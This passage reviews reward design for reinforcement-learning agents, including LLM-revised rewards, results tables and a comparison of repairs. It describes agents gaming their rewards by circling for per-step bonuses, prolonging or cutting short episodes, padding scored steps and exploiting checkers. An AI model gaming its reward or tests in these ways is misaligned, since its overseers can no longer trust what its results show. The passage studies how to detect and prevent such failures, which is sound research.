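The added reward did not always help. In a task where the agent had to cross a gap in a line of lava, the success rate was 64.4% without the added reward, 38.2% with its first version and 54.4% with the revised version. Any comparison should therefore include an agent trained on the original reward.

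### How much the diagnosis contributed

The fixed list of failure modes recovered much of the benefit. It included an instruction not to add per-step bonuses, the reward that made the agent circle. Adding warnings about what had gone wrong in a particular trial raised success by another 10 points on one task and 16 on the other, but neither difference was statistically clear.

Better instructions at the start might have made the diagnosis unnecessary. To test this, Wang and colleagues gave three language models a full description of the programming interface and the list of failure modes before the first draft. They then compared agents trained on that draft with agents trained on a revised version, in ten matched pairs for each model and task.

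| Language model | Key and door: first draft | Key and door: revised | KeyCorridor: first draft | KeyCorridor: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The most promising difference was for Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, but six of its ten pairs were tied. With so few pairs, the test could easily miss a real improvement, so revision may still help some models on some tasks. The study gives much better support for warning the model about known failures and testing its code before full training.

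A simpler search did about as well as revision with a diagnosis. It tested two drafts, kept the better one and made two revisions using only the measured results. With the same number of episodes and calls to Haiku, it reached 98.4% on the key-and-door task and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for revision with a diagnosis. These differences could also be due to chance.

The KeyCorridor figure of 86.7% in the main results is probably too high. Five smaller repeats with the default settings, each with three to five runs, had averages ranging from 35% to 71%.

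The alarm for high reward with low success also raised false positives. When the team removed it in a three-run test, KeyCorridor success rose from 71% to 100%, and they concluded that it had been triggering harmful revisions. Three runs are weak evidence of harm because KeyCorridor results vary so much, but a false alarm could easily arise. An agent that has earned two one-time bonuses of 0.3 but not yet found the goal already has a reward above 0.5. It needs more practice, but the alarm cannot distinguish it from an agent walking in circles, as stage times and the number of entries could.

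The false alarms are certain in two simulated tasks that reward a robot for running or hopping. These tasks have no test for success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero even though average rewards could be around 2,000. The alarm went off after every trial, which led the language model to remove useful parts of the reward. The effect on performance is less clear. The hopping robot scored 525, while one trained on the original reward for the same total number of episodes scored 882. But the revision method discards the agents from its trials, so its final agent had less practice. An agent trained on the original reward for only as long as that final agent scored 453.

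### Comparing the repairs

Each repair addresses a particular fault, so the diagnosis should come first.

| Repair | Failure it stops | Information it needs | New failure it can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once-only bonuses | Repeating a stage to earn its bonus again | A reliable test for each stage, and a record of past bonuses that the agent can observe | A detour to collect a bonus |
| Potential-based shaping | Lingering or looping to collect the shaping reward | A progress estimate for each state, the training discount factor and a potential of zero at the end | Slow learning from a poor estimate, or waiting for the time limit if the final potential is not zero |
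| Rewards for terminal states | Prolonging an episode, or cutting it short, because its end is worth zero | The value of each way an episode can end, or demonstrations from which to learn it | Choosing a wrong ending if all endings have the same value |
| Order enforced by memory | Skipping a step that the program records | A detector for each required event, and a record that the agent can observe | Slow learning, errors from a faulty detector, or loss of a better route |
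| Checks on unfamiliar states | Earning reward from a model's mistakes in states it does not know | Examples of familiar states and a threshold for doubt | Avoiding new solutions or ways to recover |
| Minimum-based credit | Adding well-scored steps to raise the total | A score for each step | Very short or empty answers |
| Outcome checks | Earning high step scores with a wrong result | Correct answers, or a test of the result, for at least some tasks | Skipping steps that do not affect the result, or exploiting the checker |

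The first two repairs both stop loops, but they need different information. In the *OVRL-V2* case, the program could reward each agent only once for turning towards the goal, but it would have to record that it had given the reward. Potential-based shaping would need no such record, because an agent that left the area would lose whatever reward it had gained there.

Some designers knowingly accept a shaped reward that can change the best policy, because its stronger guidance may speed up learning. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) does this by leaving the potential of the final state in place. The full procedure then corrects the bias, so the shaped reward does not determine the agent's final policy.

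When a reward enforces the order of subtasks, the designer should measure how much a faulty event detector hurts performance. *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a test that gives agents a correct reward machine and then alters the reported events with a chosen probability. Because the rules about order are correct, any loss of performance must come from the detector.

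Checks on unfamiliar states are the hardest to set. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares short clips of a robot's behaviour with a single successful demonstration. The robot earns reward only when a clip matches a later point than any it has reached before and the match is close enough to pass a confidence check. In one pair of cloth-folding recordings, the failed attempt earned half as much reward as the successful one with the confidence check, and nearly twice as much without it. Four other reward models gave the failed attempt between 82% and 97% of the successful one's total. This is only one pair of recordings, but in training on two tasks, agents also did worse without the check. They also did worse when the check was very strict, because it withheld reward for real progress.

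*Robo-Dopamine* (2025) describes a check that needs no separate detector for unfamiliar states. Its model makes two estimates of progress, one forward and one backward, which tend to agree in familiar states and differ elsewhere. The check measures uncertainty by dividing the gap between the estimates by their average. Estimates of 0.2 and 0.4 give 0.67, while 0.7 and 0.9 give 0.25, so the same gap counts for more early in the task. The check would miss an error that affected both estimates equally.

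Any such check gains reliability by discouraging the agent from trying anything new. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) acknowledges the same drawback for robots that plan with a learned model of their surroundings. The added reliability justifies this drawback for a robot that already performs well, but not for one that still has to discover how to finish the task.

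### Testing a repair

A designer can test a new reward on old recordings before training. If the designer replaced arm A's holding reward with a one-time bonus of 1 for picking up the part, the recorded episodes in which it held the part until time ran out would earn 0.8, compared with 7.5 for the correct run. If arm C's final reward depended on a recorded check, its old episodes would also earn 0.8. Both repairs remove the advantage of the behaviour found in the log.

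The test cannot reveal behaviour that no agent has tried yet, so the designer still has to retrain the agent and repeat the measurements. In the package task, Lee and colleagues' system changed the code so that the robot earned reward for moving the box forward only while both hands touched it. Over several rounds of such changes, agreement with the instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.68, and the robot still delivered the package. In a basketball task with the same system, the reward for catching the ball repeatedly discouraged the robot from exploring throws. The team suggests telling the robot explicitly which subtask it is on.

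Published rewards have usually been through several rounds of repair. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found no blatant loopholes in the self-driving research it reviewed, and suggests that designers had probably caught them by trial and error. Publishing the discarded rewards, along with logs of what the agents did, would show how often such faults arise.
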